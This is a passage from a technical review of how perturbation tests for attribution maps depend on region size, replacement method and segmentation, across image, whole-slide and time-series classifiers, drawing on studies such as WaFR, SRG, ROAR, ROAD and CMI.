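Danese and colleagues used the test to evaluate their own attribution method, Wavelet Find-and-Refine (WaFR), alongside 12 others that also alter the input. WaFR changes its region size as it runs. It divides a large image into a 4 by 4 grid, masks each square in turn and records how much the output changes. It then splits a square into quarters if masking it changed the output by more than 25% of the largest change at that level. It repeats this until the squares are 4 to 8 pixels wide. It uses another 127 random masks to rank the parts of the image that it didn't refine.

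The table below gives average log-scale deletion scores on three image sets. VisA and Real-IAD contain photographs of defective industrial products, and the third contains crops from the tissue scans. Sobol and PartitionSHAP are two of the other attribution methods.

| Images | Random map | WaFR | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| VisA, 512 to 1,168 pixels wide | 0.956 | 0.766 | Sobol, 0.736 |
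| Real-IAD, 512 to 2,992 pixels wide | 0.927 | 0.737 | RISE, 0.793 |
| Tissue crops, 512 to 8,192 pixels wide | 0.899 | 0.774 | PartitionSHAP, 0.750 |

WaFR had the best score on Real-IAD and came second on the other two, with no statistically significant difference from the leader. The VisA scores are very uncertain, with 95% intervals of plus or minus 0.138 for the random map and 0.095 for WaFR. The score can exceed 1 because masking sometimes raises the output above its starting value. LIME, a widely used method that fits a simple model to the results of many random maskings, scored 1.130 on Real-IAD, worse than the random map.

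These rankings differ from the ones Danese and colleagues got by checking where the attribution fell. On VisA, 64.8% of WaFR's positive attribution fell inside the box around the defect, against 27.1% for Sobol, although Sobol had the better deletion score. The measures can disagree because deletion uses only the order of the pixels, while the share inside the box also depends on the size of the scores. The classifier may also use parts of the image outside the marked defect.

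A random map gives a rough estimate of how small the evidence was in these images. It spreads its scores evenly, so the share inside the target box approximates the box's share of the picture. That share averaged 1.9% on VisA, 2.9% on Real-IAD and 4.7% on the tissue crops. These averages include small crops in which the target fills much of the picture, and many individual targets must have been far smaller. Still, the averages suggest that in some images a 1% step would not have covered all the evidence. The case for the log scale is strongest for the largest pictures.

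Even with log spacing, the result can depend on how removed pixels are replaced. WaFR normally masks a square by replacing it with local average colours, which removes fine detail but keeps the coarse content. Danese and colleagues also tried a version that masks with constant grey. On VisA, that version did better in log-scale deletion by 0.042, but the test also fills with grey, so the map and the test used the same replacement method. When they repeated the log-scale test with blur, the normal version did better by 0.024. It also did better, by 0.033, in a test called ROAD, which fills in removed pixels from their neighbours with some added noise.

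The map's resolution also limits how small the regions can usefully be, because starting a test at one pixel only helps if the map ranks individual pixels. Danese and colleagues had stored some maps, including the Sobol maps, at 256 to 330 pixels wide, although the images were larger. A map stored this way gives whole blocks of pixels the same or nearly the same score, so the first few readings of a very fine test may depend on how the tester breaks ties. When they checked how storage at this size affected other maps, the score of the simple covering method on VisA changed by no more than 0.001 and that of RISE by up to 0.018. On Real-IAD the RISE score changed by 0.16, and they left out the affected results.

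### Regions that grow with the image

The choice between a fixed number of pixels and a fixed share of the picture also affects how attribution methods make their maps. In the standard settings that Danese and colleagues used, the covering method divides every image into a 7 by 7 grid. Each square is 32 pixels wide in a 224-pixel image and 1,170 pixels wide in an 8,192-pixel image. Both images take 50 model runs, but the larger image gets a coarser map. Keeping the squares at 32 pixels would take 65,537 runs on the larger image.

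They measured the effect on the artificial images by checking whether the highest-scoring pixel lay on the target. For methods whose regions grow with the image, the success rate fell to 7% or less at 8,192 pixels. WaFR stayed at 99.5% or above and needed only about five more runs each time the image width doubled. These images suit WaFR's search because each contains a single compact target. When images contained several copies of the target, any one of which was enough for the prediction, WaFR and three other methods recovered between 29% and 70% of the copies. Removing one copy changed the prediction little while the others remained, and the same redundancy hid the pattern in the worked example.

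Danese and colleagues also used the artificial images to measure the effect of misalignment. They moved a target across the corner where four regions meet and recorded how reliably each map scored pixels in the target above those around it. On this scale, 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. h-Shap, another method that divides the image into quarters, scored 0.885 with the target aligned to the grid. Its score dropped to 0.782 and 0.693 as the target moved across the boundary by an eighth and a quarter of its width. With the target centred on the corner, it scored 0.522, barely better than chance. WaFR scored 1.000, 0.951, 0.900 and 0.995 in the same positions. Its search also splits the target, but removing a part changed the output enough that the search kept refining the squares around the corner.

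Smaller regions don't fix everything for images either. Danese and colleagues used a limit of 8 pixels for WaFR's smallest squares and also tested other limits. Stopping at 16 or 32 pixels made the maps less precise. Going down to 4 pixels raised the share of attribution inside the target box by 0.059 on VisA, but took about 25% more runs.

### Whole slides

For complete tissue scans, Danese and colleagues masked patches instead of single pixels. The classifier cuts the slide into patches 224 pixels wide, extracts features from each one and combines them into a prediction, so a patch is the natural region to mask. The filter that screens out areas without tissue usually removes masked patches, which means the classifier doesn't have to process grey areas.

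The deletion test for slides removes the highest-ranked 0.1% to 10% of the tissue patches and averages the predicted tumour probability along the curve. Removing patches one at a time took a median of 18,299 runs per slide, which implies about 18,300 tissue patches, so the first 0.1% is about 18 patches. At the scan's resolution of roughly half a micrometre per pixel, 18 patches have the area of a square about half a millimetre wide. Some metastases in these data are only 0.2 mm across. On the largest images, the first step may therefore remove a small tumour completely, which is the problem log-scale deletion was designed to avoid.

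The slide test separated the methods only slightly. On 30 slides from five other hospitals, WaFR's deletion score was 0.538, which was 0.043 better than a random order of patches. It was 0.039 better than RISE on the slides that both methods explained. WaFR's lead over RISE was much larger in localisation, at 0.329. The deletion differences may be small because many slides contain several tumours, and a classifier can keep predicting a tumour as long as one of them remains. In the main localisation test, 41 of the 45 slides had more than one annotated tumour area.

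Danese and colleagues also made maps using the finest available region, a single patch. They removed each patch by itself and scored it by the change in a second slide classifier's output. The top-ranked patch was in a tumour on all ten slides, but the rest of the ranking was poor, with a localisation score of 0.561, where 0.5 is chance. WaFR reached 0.939 with a median of 200 runs, about 90 times fewer than removing every patch singly. But the single-patch map had a slightly better deletion score, 0.539 against 0.562, where lower is better. On these slides, a map could rank most of the tumour badly and still do as well in the deletion test as one that outlined it.

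## Scattered pixels, square tiles and superpixels compared

Two perturbation tests can remove the same share of an image but damage it very differently. Suppose a tester removes 7,500 pixels, about 15%, from a 224-by-224 image. Removing them as one square creates roughly 350 borders where a removed pixel touches an intact one, while removing them at random creates about 25,000. In the worked example, each border lowered the output by a known amount. With a real network, the tester doesn't know how much each border lowers the output or how much of the drop comes from missing content.

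### Scattered pixels against solid areas

Wang and Wang used random masking as a control for this kind of damage. They masked ImageNet photographs in the order given by each of six attribution methods and in random order, replacing pixels with zeros in some runs and with noise in others. Although the random order ignores the content, it lowered the class score faster at first than the order from Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM works from a late, low-resolution layer of the network. This advantage faded as they masked more of the picture.

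Three of the six methods highlight scattered pixels, and these consistently beat the three whose top pixels form patches, as Grad-CAM's do. Wang and Wang call the scattering pixel isolation and suspect that it lowers the score by itself. The ranking alone can't prove this, because the methods with scattered pixels might be better at finding what the network uses.

Wang and Wang designed a reference experiment to distinguish between the two explanations. They took the N highest-scoring pixels on a Grad-CAM map and masked n of them at random. N ranged from 15,000 to 30,000, or 30% to 60% of the image, and n ranged from 0 to N. When n is small, the mask is a scatter of pixels inside the area that Grad-CAM selected. When n reaches N, the mask is identical to ordinary Grad-CAM masking. They prove that the expected fraction of the randomly masked pixels that are also among Grad-CAM's top n is n/N.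 For example, if they mask 7,500 of 15,000 reference pixels, about half of the masked pixels are also among Grad-CAM's top 7,500.

Random masking inside the selected area lowered the score faster than either ordinary Grad-CAM masking or random masking of the whole image. The comparison with ordinary Grad-CAM masking shows the effect of scattering, because the scattered mask included lower-ranked pixels and should have removed less of the relevant content, yet the score fell faster. The comparison with whole-image random masking shows the effect of location, because both masks are scattered but only one stays inside the selected area. The area Grad-CAM selected therefore contained something the network used, even though Grad-CAM initially did worse than a random order in the ordinary test.

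The number of borders fits this account. The scattered mask's lead over ordinary Grad-CAM masking was largest when n was about half of N, which is also when a random mask inside a solid area has the most borders. But borders can't be the only cause. For N = 15,000, that mask had about 15,000 borders, yet it did more damage than 7,500 pixels scattered over the whole picture, which had 25,000.

Scattering also changes which content is missing. A solid mask might cover a dog's head and leave its body intact, while a scattered mask removes pixels from both. Some of the damage that Wang and Wang attribute to isolation could come from this wider coverage. They acknowledge that they couldn't change the masked area, the isolation or the number of pixels without affecting the others. The experiment shows that both isolation and location matter, but doesn't measure how much each contributes.

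A test that removes single pixels therefore favors noisy maps. Removing regions of a fixed size reduces this advantage because, although the regions can still be scattered or clustered, the number of borders differs less between maps.

### From 25 superpixels to 5,000

Blücher and colleagues varied the grain directly. They divided images into superpixels, irregular regions of similar, adjacent pixels that a segmentation algorithm finds. They used four settings for the number of superpixels, which correspond to the following sizes in an image 224 pixels wide:

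| Superpixels per image | Average pixels in each | Width of a square with the same area | Share of the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2,007 | 45 pixels | 4% |
| 100 | 502 | 22 pixels | 1% |
| 500 | 100 | 10 pixels | 0.2% |
| 5,000 | 10 | 3 pixels | 0.02% |

The setting with 500 superpixels is closest to the original 9 by 9 patches. Blücher and colleagues combined each setting with five replacement methods and two versions of ResNet-50, which gave 40 setups. Three of the replacements are simple: the average colour of the dataset, a colour drawn from the image itself, and content from a random training image. The other two are inpainting methods. One extends the surrounding pixels into the gap, and the other uses a diffusion model, a network that generates realistic images.

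Blücher and colleagues used each of 40 setups to rank five attribution methods and a random map on 100 ImageNet images. The setups produced 17 different rankings in most-relevant-first (MoRF) order and 23 in least-relevant-first (LeRF) order. They warn that someone who wanted a particular method to win could, in principle, pick the setup that favours it.

To compare the setups without relying on any attribution method, they replaced superpixels in random order, recorded the output for the class the model had originally predicted, and averaged it along the curve. They call this average the reference out-of-model-scope score, or R-OMS. A high score means that the model still recognises the damaged picture, which they take as a sign that its outputs are reliable. The score is also what a random map would get in the perturbation test.

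These scores are the evidence that simple fills are more reliable with large superpixels and inpainting with small ones, as mentioned in the worked example. Large gaps are harder to fill plausibly than small ones, even when the total missing area is the same.

A high score can also mean that the replacement restored the removed evidence. R-OMS can't distinguish a failed removal from a model that handles missing content well. The better scores for inpainting with 5,000 superpixels may therefore reflect both more natural images and weaker removal.

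The replacement method had the largest influence on R-OMS. The number of superpixels and the choice of model had less, and the shape of the superpixels had the least. For the rankings of attribution methods, the number of superpixels mattered more. Blücher and colleagues scored each ranking by its agreement with the most frequent one, giving extra weight to the top places, and then checked how well each setting predicted that agreement:

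| Setting or measure | Correlation, MoRF | Correlation, LeRF |
|---|---|---|
| Number of superpixels | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| Replacement method | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| Model | 0.23 | 0.22 |
| R-OMS | 0.79 | 0.45 |

Sorting the rankings at random gives correlations that vary around zero with a standard deviation of 0.16. The figures for the replacement method are biased upward, because replacement methods have no natural order and Blücher and colleagues used whichever order gave the highest correlation. Of the three settings, the number of superpixels predicted the ranking best. But the most frequent ranking depends on which setups the study included, so the correlations can't show which number of superpixels is right.

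### Adding the two orders together

The two removal orders disagreed partly because they have different amounts of room to separate good maps from bad ones. Suppose a random map averages 0.8 along the curve. A perfect map could lower the MoRF average by up to 0.8 but raise the LeRF average by only 0.2. If the random map instead averages 0.2, because the replacement damages the image badly, LeRF has more room than MoRF. Consistent with this, as R-OMS rose, the spread between the methods' curves grew in MoRF order (a correlation of 0.88) and shrank in LeRF order (−0.92).

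Blücher and colleagues therefore combine the orders in what they call the symmetric relevance gain, or SRG:

SRG = (LeRF average − random average) + (random average − MoRF average) = LeRF average − MoRF average

In SRG, the random average cancels, leaving the gap between the LeRF and MoRF orders, averaged over the whole curve. With SRG, the 40 setups produced 7 different rankings, which disagreed only about neighbouring or low-ranked methods. The score also varied less across setups. For LRP, the standard deviation was about 0.02 with SRG, compared with about 0.10 for the MoRF part alone and 0.11 for the LeRF part.

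This is much less variation than in the worked example, where the gap ranged from 0 to 0.95 as the region size and grid position changed. Averaging probably explains most of the difference, because the worked example measured the gap for one input at one point on the curve, while SRG averages over 100 images and every stage of removal. A grid that splits the evidence in one image may fit the evidence in another well. The stability of SRG is therefore more reassuring for ranking methods than for checking a single explanation.

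SRG doesn't entirely remove the effect of region size. Both orders start with the intact image and end with the fully altered one, so those two readings can't contribute to the gap. With n regions, the largest possible SRG is (n − 1)/n under the formula Blücher and colleagues use. This limit is 0.5 for an image split into halves, 0.96 for 25 superpixels, and almost 1 for 5,000. The subtraction also cancels only damage that is the same in both orders. If a map's high scores are clustered and its low scores are scattered, removing the same share of the image creates more borders in the LeRF order than in the other, and the gap shrinks.

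In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) tested SRG on a larger and different set of attribution methods and a wider range of replacements. They found that its rankings weren't entirely consistent across replacements, and concluded that something besides the random average must contribute to the disagreement.

### Squares, superpixels and visible outlines

Blücher and colleagues treat groups of pixels as features because neighbouring pixels carry much the same information. IROF (iterative removal of features), which Rieger and Hansen introduced in 2020, already used whole superpixels. It ranks them by average attribution and removes them one at a time, so a full curve with 100 superpixels takes only 100 alterations.

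Superpixels make it harder to compare maps at an equal share of pixels removed. A segmentation might put a whole blue sky into one region and divide a bird into ten. If a curve counts superpixels, removing the sky is one step and removing the bird's beak is another, although the sky may be a hundred times larger. A map that ranks large regions highly can lower the output faster because its early steps remove more of the picture. Plotting the output against the share of pixels removed corrects the axis, but some steps are still much longer than others.

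Blücher and colleagues compared four region shapes on images divided into about 75 regions each: squares, two versions of SLIC, which groups pixels by colour and position, and regions from the Segment Anything Model (SAM), a network trained to outline objects. With the three simple fills, SAM regions gave higher R-OMS scores than the other shapes. With the inpainting methods, scores fell as the shapes became more irregular. The choice of replacement mattered least with SAM regions. Even so, Blücher and colleagues advise that SAM is generally not worth the computation it requires, because shape had less influence than any other setting.

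The outline of the mask may explain the higher scores with simple fills. If a tester paints a dog-shaped region grey, the dog's silhouette is still visible. Rong, Leemann and colleagues, who introduced the ROAD test in 2022, argue that a mask's shape can leak information, and Blücher and colleagues connect their result to that argument. The leak makes the altered image score as more reliable on R-OMS, because the model still predicts the original class. In a perturbation test this is a fault, because the tester has removed the dog's colour and texture but not its shape.

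A single square tile can't leak an object's outline as precisely, but a group of tiles can. If a map highlights a dog and the tester removes all the highlighted tiles, the removed area approximates the dog's shape, and smaller tiles approximate it more closely.

### Regions that build the map

Some attribution methods also use superpixels, but results about those methods don't directly show which regions are best for testing. In *A Super-pixel-based Approach to the Stable Interpretation of Neural Networks*, Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built maps by averaging the gradient inside each superpixel and giving every pixel in it that average. This made maps from separately trained networks more alike. They tested the maps with deletion and insertion on 200 ImageNet images, and compared them with maps built from the same number of squares or random groups of pixels.

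| Test | Attribution method | Single pixels | Superpixels | Squares | Random groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion, lower is better | Simple gradient | 14.0 | 13.8 | 21.4 | 23.0 |
| | Integrated Gradients | 11.3 | 13.4 | 18.5 | 21.2 |
| | SmoothGrad | 11.1 | 11.1 | 20.9 | 20.4 |
| Insertion, higher is better | Simple gradient | 54.2 | 62.9 | 58.0 | 42.9 |
| | Integrated Gradients | 60.5 | 64.4 | 61.8 | 49.3 |
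| | SmoothGrad | 60.3 | 63.7 | 60.9 | 44.8 |

SmoothGrad averages the gradients from several noisy copies of the image. With all three methods, superpixel maps scored much better than square ones in deletion and slightly better in insertion. A square that crosses an object's edge averages the object's scores with the background's, while a superpixel usually stays on one side of the edge.

All the pixels in a group have the same score, so the test tends to remove them together. The regions used to build the map therefore also affect the shape of the damage, even though the test itself has no regions. Averaging over random groups should destroy most of the information in a map, and in the table the insertion scores for these maps are 12 to 16 points below those for squares. Yet their deletion scores are close to those for squares, and slightly better with SmoothGrad. The shape of the damage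 may explain this difference. Removing scattered pixels does damage regardless of their content, as Wang and Wang found, so deletion overrates the random groups. Insertion has the opposite bias, since a blank image with a few scattered pixels restored looks like noise.

Gong and colleagues also varied superpixel size. Dividing an image into 1,000 to 2,000 regions made the maps more stable with little loss of faithfulness, while very large superpixels reduced both stability and faithfulness. In a 224 × 224 pixel image, that is 25 to 50 pixels per region. This recommendation applies only to building maps, where larger regions erase detail. Testing the maps may require larger regions to overcome redundancy.

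In *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality More Than the Choice of Perturbation-based XAI Method*, Pihlgren and Främling (2024) kept the number of regions almost constant and varied their shape. They built maps by masking either the squares of a 7 by 7 grid or SLIC superpixels, with SLIC set to produce 49 regions. They used SRG to score more than 300 combinations of settings on 1,000 images and three networks.

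The choice of regions affected the average score more than the choice of attribution formula, even though the study's competing methods are named after their formulas. With the formula from RISE, the average was 15.8% for squares and 18.0% for superpixels. On squares, the average ranged only from 14.6% to 15.8% across the four formulas tested under the same conditions.

Pihlgren and Främling also tried giving each pixel its own score by blending the scores of nearby regions. This raised the RISE average to 17.8% for squares and 18.8% for superpixels, and cut the superpixels' lead from 2.2 points to 1.0. Part of the gain may arise because blending avoids most ties between pixel scores. The test's ten readings are about 11% of the image apart, or between five and six grid squares, so a reading can fall partway through a square. If that square's pixels all have the same score, an arbitrary rule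 decides which of them to remove.

The overlap between building and testing a map also affects the final ranking by Blücher and colleagues. They used 25 superpixels both to calculate Shapley values, which average the effect of adding a region to many combinations of the others, and to run the test. Shapley values scored 0.47 and LRP scored 0.35. LRP scores single pixels, so they averaged its scores within each superpixel before ranking. When they calculated the Shapley values with a different replacement from the one in the test, the score fell to 0.40, still ahead of LRP. They report no similar check with different regions, so some of the remaining lead could come from building and testing the map on the same 25 superpixels.

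### Training on damaged images

Retraining is the most direct way to stop a network from reacting to holes that were absent from its training images. In ROAR (remove and retrain), Hooker and colleagues remove the highest-ranked pixels from the training and test images, train a new model and measure its accuracy. They repeat this with different shares of pixels removed. If the map is good, the remaining pixels should contain little that the new model can learn from.

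Retraining removes much of the penalty for unfamiliar borders, but it can reverse the effect of region size. Hooker and colleagues' retrained models could still classify many pictures with a random 90% of the features missing, because the remaining features were spread across the whole picture. If a tester removed 90% of a 224-pixel image as one central square, only a frame less than 6 pixels wide would remain, and even a retrained model could not recognize most objects from it. Scattered removal does extra damage to the original network but leaves more useful information for a retrained one. Anyone using ROAR still has to choose a region size, and comparing several sizes means training a new set of models for each.

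ROAR also ranked plain gradients, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients below a random map. In *Feature Perturbation Augmentation for Reliable Evaluation of Importance Estimators in Neural Networks*, Brocki and Chung (2023) found all three better than random, and they note that other tests, including IROF, also rank Integrated Gradients above random. They think ROAR's ranking arises because, as already described, a retrained model may use different information from the original. Leaking masks are another possible explanation. If an attribution method removes the pixels along a bird's outline, the holes show the bird's shape, and a retrained model can learn to classify the image from them.

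Brocki and Chung train the model only once, before computing any attribution maps, and randomly damage the images in about half of the training batches. For ImageNet and Food101, a collection of food photographs, they set up to 30% of the pixels to zero at random and add blank squares up to 10 pixels wide. They then produce the maps from this same model and test them on it, which avoids a mismatch between the explained network and the tested one.

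They compared it with an ordinary network and with one trained on images that each had a single random rectangle blanked out. Some of their maps give negative scores to pixels that count against the predicted class. LeRF order removes these pixels first, so the output should rise at the start. It rose in the network trained on scattered pixels and small squares, but fell immediately in the ordinary network. It also fell immediately in the network trained on rectangles, because training with one solid region missing had not prepared that network for scattered missing pixels.

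The order gaps on Food101 changed considerably:

| Attribution map | Ordinary training | Trained on pixels and small squares |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 11.6 | 67.7 |
| Gradient times input | 8.7 | 66.0 |
| SmoothGrad times input | 30.3 | 69.4 |
| Gradient, ignoring signs | 15.5 | 24.8 |
| Squared SmoothGrad | 31.2 | 31.3 |
| Random | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Squared SmoothGrad had the largest gap between the LeRF and MoRF curves after ordinary training, but its gap was well below those of the three signed maps after training on damaged images. Subtracting the MoRF curve from the LeRF curve did not make the ranking independent of how the network reacts to masks. However, the two columns describe different networks, and training on damaged images may have changed what the network relies on as well as how it reacts to damage, so some maps could have become more accurate.

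The training lowered accuracy from 76.2% to 74.7% on ImageNet and from 83.5% to 81.5% on Food101. It also doesn't help someone who has to explain a network already in use. Brocki and Chung add that random damage can't prepare a network for every mask an attribution map might produce, because those masks aren't random.

The tests removed single pixels, so they don't show how the network would perform with larger regions removed. Training with rectangles failed, which suggests that the damage in training should resemble the damage in the test. Training with squares up to 10 pixels wide is a reasonable match for testing with 9 by 9 patches, but if an image is divided into 25 superpixels, removing one would leave a hole about 45 pixels wide. A fair comparison of region sizes would require training the network on all of them.

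*AttributionLab* supports this approach, because its perturbation scores were more trustworthy for controlled networks that handled new kinds of input predictably. However, such training can make the effects of redundancy worse, as in the worked example.

### Filling the gaps more convincingly

ROAD (remove and debias) changes how missing pixels are replaced, without changing the network. It estimates each missing pixel as a weighted average of its neighbours, solves for all the missing pixels together, and adds a little noise so the filled areas don't stand out. This is meant to make the mask hard to detect, which should reduce both border distortion and the information leaked by the mask's outline.

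The effect of this replacement still depends on region size. Like other forms of interpolation, it nearly restores an isolated pixel but fills the middle of a large hole with a smooth blend of distant colours. Blücher and colleagues did not test ROAD, but their simpler inpainting method, which also fills gaps from the surroundings, preserved the original prediction better with small superpixels. ROAD therefore makes small regions less disruptive partly because it removes less information.

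Picard and colleagues measured this conflict between removing content and keeping images natural, using 11 replacement methods on more than 20,000 explanations. They used the fall in the network's raw class scores to measure how much information a replacement removed. They measured how unusual the altered image was by the distance between the network's internal response to it and the nearest response to a training image. Among existing fixed replacements, those that removed information more efficiently also pushed images out of distribution faster, and none did well on both measures.

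Picard and colleagues also show that different replacements can favour different attribution methods, even in a model with no redundancy and no reaction to borders. In a linear model with output 2 × a + 1 × b, where a = 1 and b = 5, replacing a with zero changes the output by 2 and replacing b with zero changes it by 5, so b looks more important. Adding noise with an average of 0.5 changes the output by 1 on average for a and by 0.5 for b, so a looks more important. They prove more generally that zero replacement favours methods that multiply the weight by the input, while additive noise favours methods that use the gradient alone. Changing the region size can't resolve this disagreement, because the two replacements measure different properties of the same features.

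Inpainting can fail in a different way, by restoring the evidence that the tester removed. For example, a classifier might recognise huskies by the snow behind them. A faithful map highlights the snow, so the tester removes it, and the inpainting method fills the gap with more snow. The output for "husky" stays high, which makes the faithful map look wrong. A larger region doesn't help as long as there is snow around its edge. If the tester removes the husky instead, the method may fill small gaps with fur, but it may fill one large gap with snow and so strengthen the evidence for "husky".

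For this reason, Picard and colleagues argue that the replacement should depend on the network but not on the image. For each network, they generate one image that brings the activity just before the final layer as close to zero as possible, and copy the missing pixels from it. This removed information more efficiently than the existing fixed replacements while staying closer to the training data. But they point out that pasting in any content without regard to the rest of the picture breaks the picture's structure. The generated image may also not stay neutral when it is divided into pieces, and smaller regions divide it into more pieces.

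## Time series: regions of 2.5% against 10%

In a time series, a region is a stretch of consecutive points, so a tester can change its size without changing its shape. Šimić and colleagues ran all their perturbation tests twice, once with regions covering 2.5% of the series and once with 10%.

The five datasets come from the UCR archive, a public collection for testing time series classifiers. FordA and FordB contain engine recordings in which the classifier must detect a symptom of a fault. ECG1 and ECG2 contain fetal heart traces in more than two classes. Wafer contains sensor readings from chip manufacturing, and the task is to find rare anomalies.

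They tested five kinds of network: two convolutional networks (ResNet and Inception), a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a vision transformer adapted to time series, and an LSTM, which reads the series from start to end. For each dataset and kind of network, they trained 30 models and kept the five that scored best on the test set.

In a Ford recording, which has 500 points, a 2.5% region covers about 12 points and a 10% region covers 50. In a Wafer trace, which has 152 points, the regions cover about 4 and 15. Šimić and colleagues used shares of the input so that they could compare datasets, but 2.5% might cover a whole spike in one dataset and only part of a spike in another.

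### Where the advice of 2% to 5% comes from

Šimić and colleagues advise that the region size should "neither be too large, nor too small", and give 2% to 5% of the input length as an example. They base this on their earlier conference paper, *Perturbation Effect* (Simic, Sabol and Veas, 2022). Its abstract mentions region size as one of the factors they studied, but doesn't give the sizes.

The 2025 paper, too, is unclear about which sizes the 2022 experiments used. Its overview of the experiments italicizes new settings but not 2.5% or 10%, which suggests that the 2022 experiments had already used both. The text, however, presents 10% as a much larger size that the researchers included to see its effect.

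They also describe the earlier result in two ways, once as support for a middle range and once as showing that smaller regions were better. Only the first description sets a lower limit. The 2025 experiments can't show which is right, because they include no regions smaller than 2.5%. They also include none between 2.5% and 10%, so they don't test the upper limit of 5%.

### Three scores

Šimić and colleagues compare the sizes with a score that has two parts. The first is the decaying degradation score (DDS), which adds up the weighted order gaps described earlier:

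DDS = Σ (Lᵢ − Mᵢ) × ((n − i + 1)/n)³, summed over i = 1, 2, …, n

Here Lᵢ and Mᵢ are the model's outputs at reading i in LeRF and MoRF order, and n is the number of readings. They divide the result by the largest value it can take:

maximum DDS = Σ ((n − i + 1)/n)³, summed over i = 2, 3, …, n

The second sum starts at 2, which makes sense if the first reading is of the intact input, where the two curves are equal. A normalised score of 1 then means that altering the top region destroyed the prediction, while altering the lowest-ranked regions had no effect. If the first reading came after the first alteration, a perfect map tested with five regions would score 2.25, outside the stated range of −1 to 1.

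The second part is the perturbation effect size (PES), the measure of consistency mentioned earlier:

PES = (inputs with DDS above 0 − inputs with DDS below 0) / all inputs

The consistency-magnitude index (CMI) is the harmonic mean of the PES and the average DDS, ignoring their signs:

CMI = 2 / (1/|DDS| + 1/|PES|), or 0 if DDS and PES have opposite signs

The CMI is a harmonic mean, so it stays low if either part is low. A replacement that barely alters the input might produce a tiny positive gap for almost every input, giving a DDS of 0.02 and a PES of 0.8. Their ordinary average would be 0.41, but the CMI is 0.04.

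Because the CMI ignores the signs of the DDS and PES, a map with a DDS of −0.4 and a PES of −0.9 gets the same CMI as a map with 0.4 and 0.9, although it ranks the regions backwards. Šimić and colleagues argue that a consistently backwards map is still useful because its user can reverse the ranking. Anyone who picks an attribution method by its CMI therefore needs to check the signs first.

They rank the attribution methods separately with each replacement, then take a weighted average of the ranks. Each replacement's weight is the square of the highest CMI that any attribution method reached with it. In their example, the highest CMI is 0.0491 with uniform noise and 0.4506 with mean replacement, so the ranking from mean replacement counts about 84 times as much. Feature ablation, which removes features and records how the output changes, ranks first with noise and third with the mean. Its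 weighted rank is 2.98, almost the same as its rank with the mean alone.

### Larger regions lowered the scores

The highest CMI fell for almost every replacement when the regions grew from 2.5% to 10%. The most detailed figures are for Inception on ECG1:

| Highest CMI, Inception on ECG1 | 2.5% regions | 10% regions |
|---|---|---|
| With the best replacement for each size | 0.7155 (zero or mean) | 0.6209 (cubic interpolation) |
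| With zero replacement at both sizes | 0.7155 | 0.5029 |
| Average over all replacements | 0.44 | 0.34 |

The row for zero replacement is the cleanest comparison because a replaced point becomes zero whether its region is short or long. The two tests therefore differ only in how the points are grouped and how often the output is read. The loss in this row is 0.21, more than twice the loss of 0.09 when the tester uses the best replacement for each size.

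These figures are averages over five trained models. The standard deviation across models was about 0.06 for the best small-region result and 0.05 for the best large-region result. The loss of 0.09 is therefore not much larger than the usual difference between two models, while the loss with zero replacement is much larger.

Averaged over the replacements, the highest CMI fell by 0.039 for the LSTM and by 0.079 to 0.095 for the other four networks.

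The effect of region size depended even more on the data. Šimić and colleagues report a fall of about 0.32 on FordA and 0.22 on FordB, but only 0.04 to 0.06 on the other three datasets. The fall on FordA seems to come from a single replacement that was best with small regions and poor with large ones, so using a different replacement for large regions would probably recover some of the loss. On FordB the same replacements were best at both sizes, so switching wouldn't help.

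Šimić and colleagues suspect dilution but don't explain why it would affect the Ford data most. One possible reason is that engine recordings are periodic. If the informative moments recur throughout a recording, any stretch of 50 points mixes them with uninformative ones. Small regions can isolate these moments, as they could with the scattered pattern in the worked example. Measuring how the attribution is spread along the recordings could help check this.

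### Different replacements suit different sizes

On ECG1 and ECG2, cubic interpolation was among the weaker replacements with small regions but the best with large ones. Its highest CMI rose by 0.25 on ECG1 and 0.21 on ECG2, partly because interpolation removes very little when the gaps are short.

Interpolated values may also become unrealistic when gaps are long. Šimić and colleagues define the cubic fill as a curve through the three nearest points before the gap and the nearest point after it. On a series scaled to a standard deviation of 1, an error of 0.01 in the last point before the gap shifts the curve by up to 0.17 inside a gap of 12 points, and by up to 2.1, about two standard deviations, inside a gap of 50. If their code follows this definition, large regions can fill a noisy signal with values far from anything the model has seen. Some of the improvement could then come from harsher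 damage to the series as well as from better removal.

Neighbour-window methods fill a region with a copy of the stretch before it, the stretch after it, or half of each. They showed the opposite pattern, working better with small regions on most datasets. On FordA they fell by 0.32, going from the best replacements to ones that Šimić and colleagues say testers should avoid.

Periodicity might explain this too. If a region is as long as one cycle of the signal, the neighbouring stretch is nearly identical, so copying it restores what the tester removed, but if the region is half a cycle long, the copy may be close to the reverse of the original. The effect of a neighbour-window replacement would then depend on the region's length relative to the cycle, and a tester could plot this relationship before choosing a size.

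The pattern reversed on Wafer, where the neighbour-window methods did better with large regions. Šimić and colleagues report this reversal but don't explain it. One possible explanation is that copying 4 neighbouring points hardly changes a slow-moving signal, while copying 15 brings in a different stage of the manufacturing process.

Three replacements did well at both sizes: zero, the mean of the series, and a Laplace filter, which replaces each point with a measure of how sharply the signal bends there. Šimić and colleagues recommend all three as defaults, but they are often similar in practice. The archive's series are normalised to a mean of zero, so the first two insert the same value, and their reported scores are identical to four decimal places. The Laplace filter also produces values near zero when the signal is smooth, because a smooth signal bends little from one point to the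 next. With Inception on ECG1, the filter scored 0.7136 and the other two scored 0.7155. The difference was larger with ResNet on Wafer, where the filter scored 0.4598 and the other two scored 0.3977.

This near-duplication also affects the weighted ranking, which counts what is effectively the same result twice, once for zero replacement and once for mean replacement. Someone testing whether a finding holds when the replacement changes should combine one of these three with a very different method, such as strong noise or a neighbour-window method. In a later example, Šimić and colleagues choose zero, Laplace, uniform noise, Gaussian blur and a method that repeats the last value before the gap.

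### The ranking of attribution methods hardly changed

The scores fell, but the weighted ranking stayed almost the same. Across all five networks, the only significant changes were for feature ablation and Integrated Gradients, which stayed in first and second place.

The result applies to an average over 23 replacements in which the unsuitable ones have little weight. Šimić and colleagues expected this procedure to make the ranking stable, and the result is a good argument for using several replacements. It doesn't show that a test with a single replacement would rank the methods in the same order at both sizes. The order might differ, because on ECG1 the best replacement with small regions was only third best with large ones.

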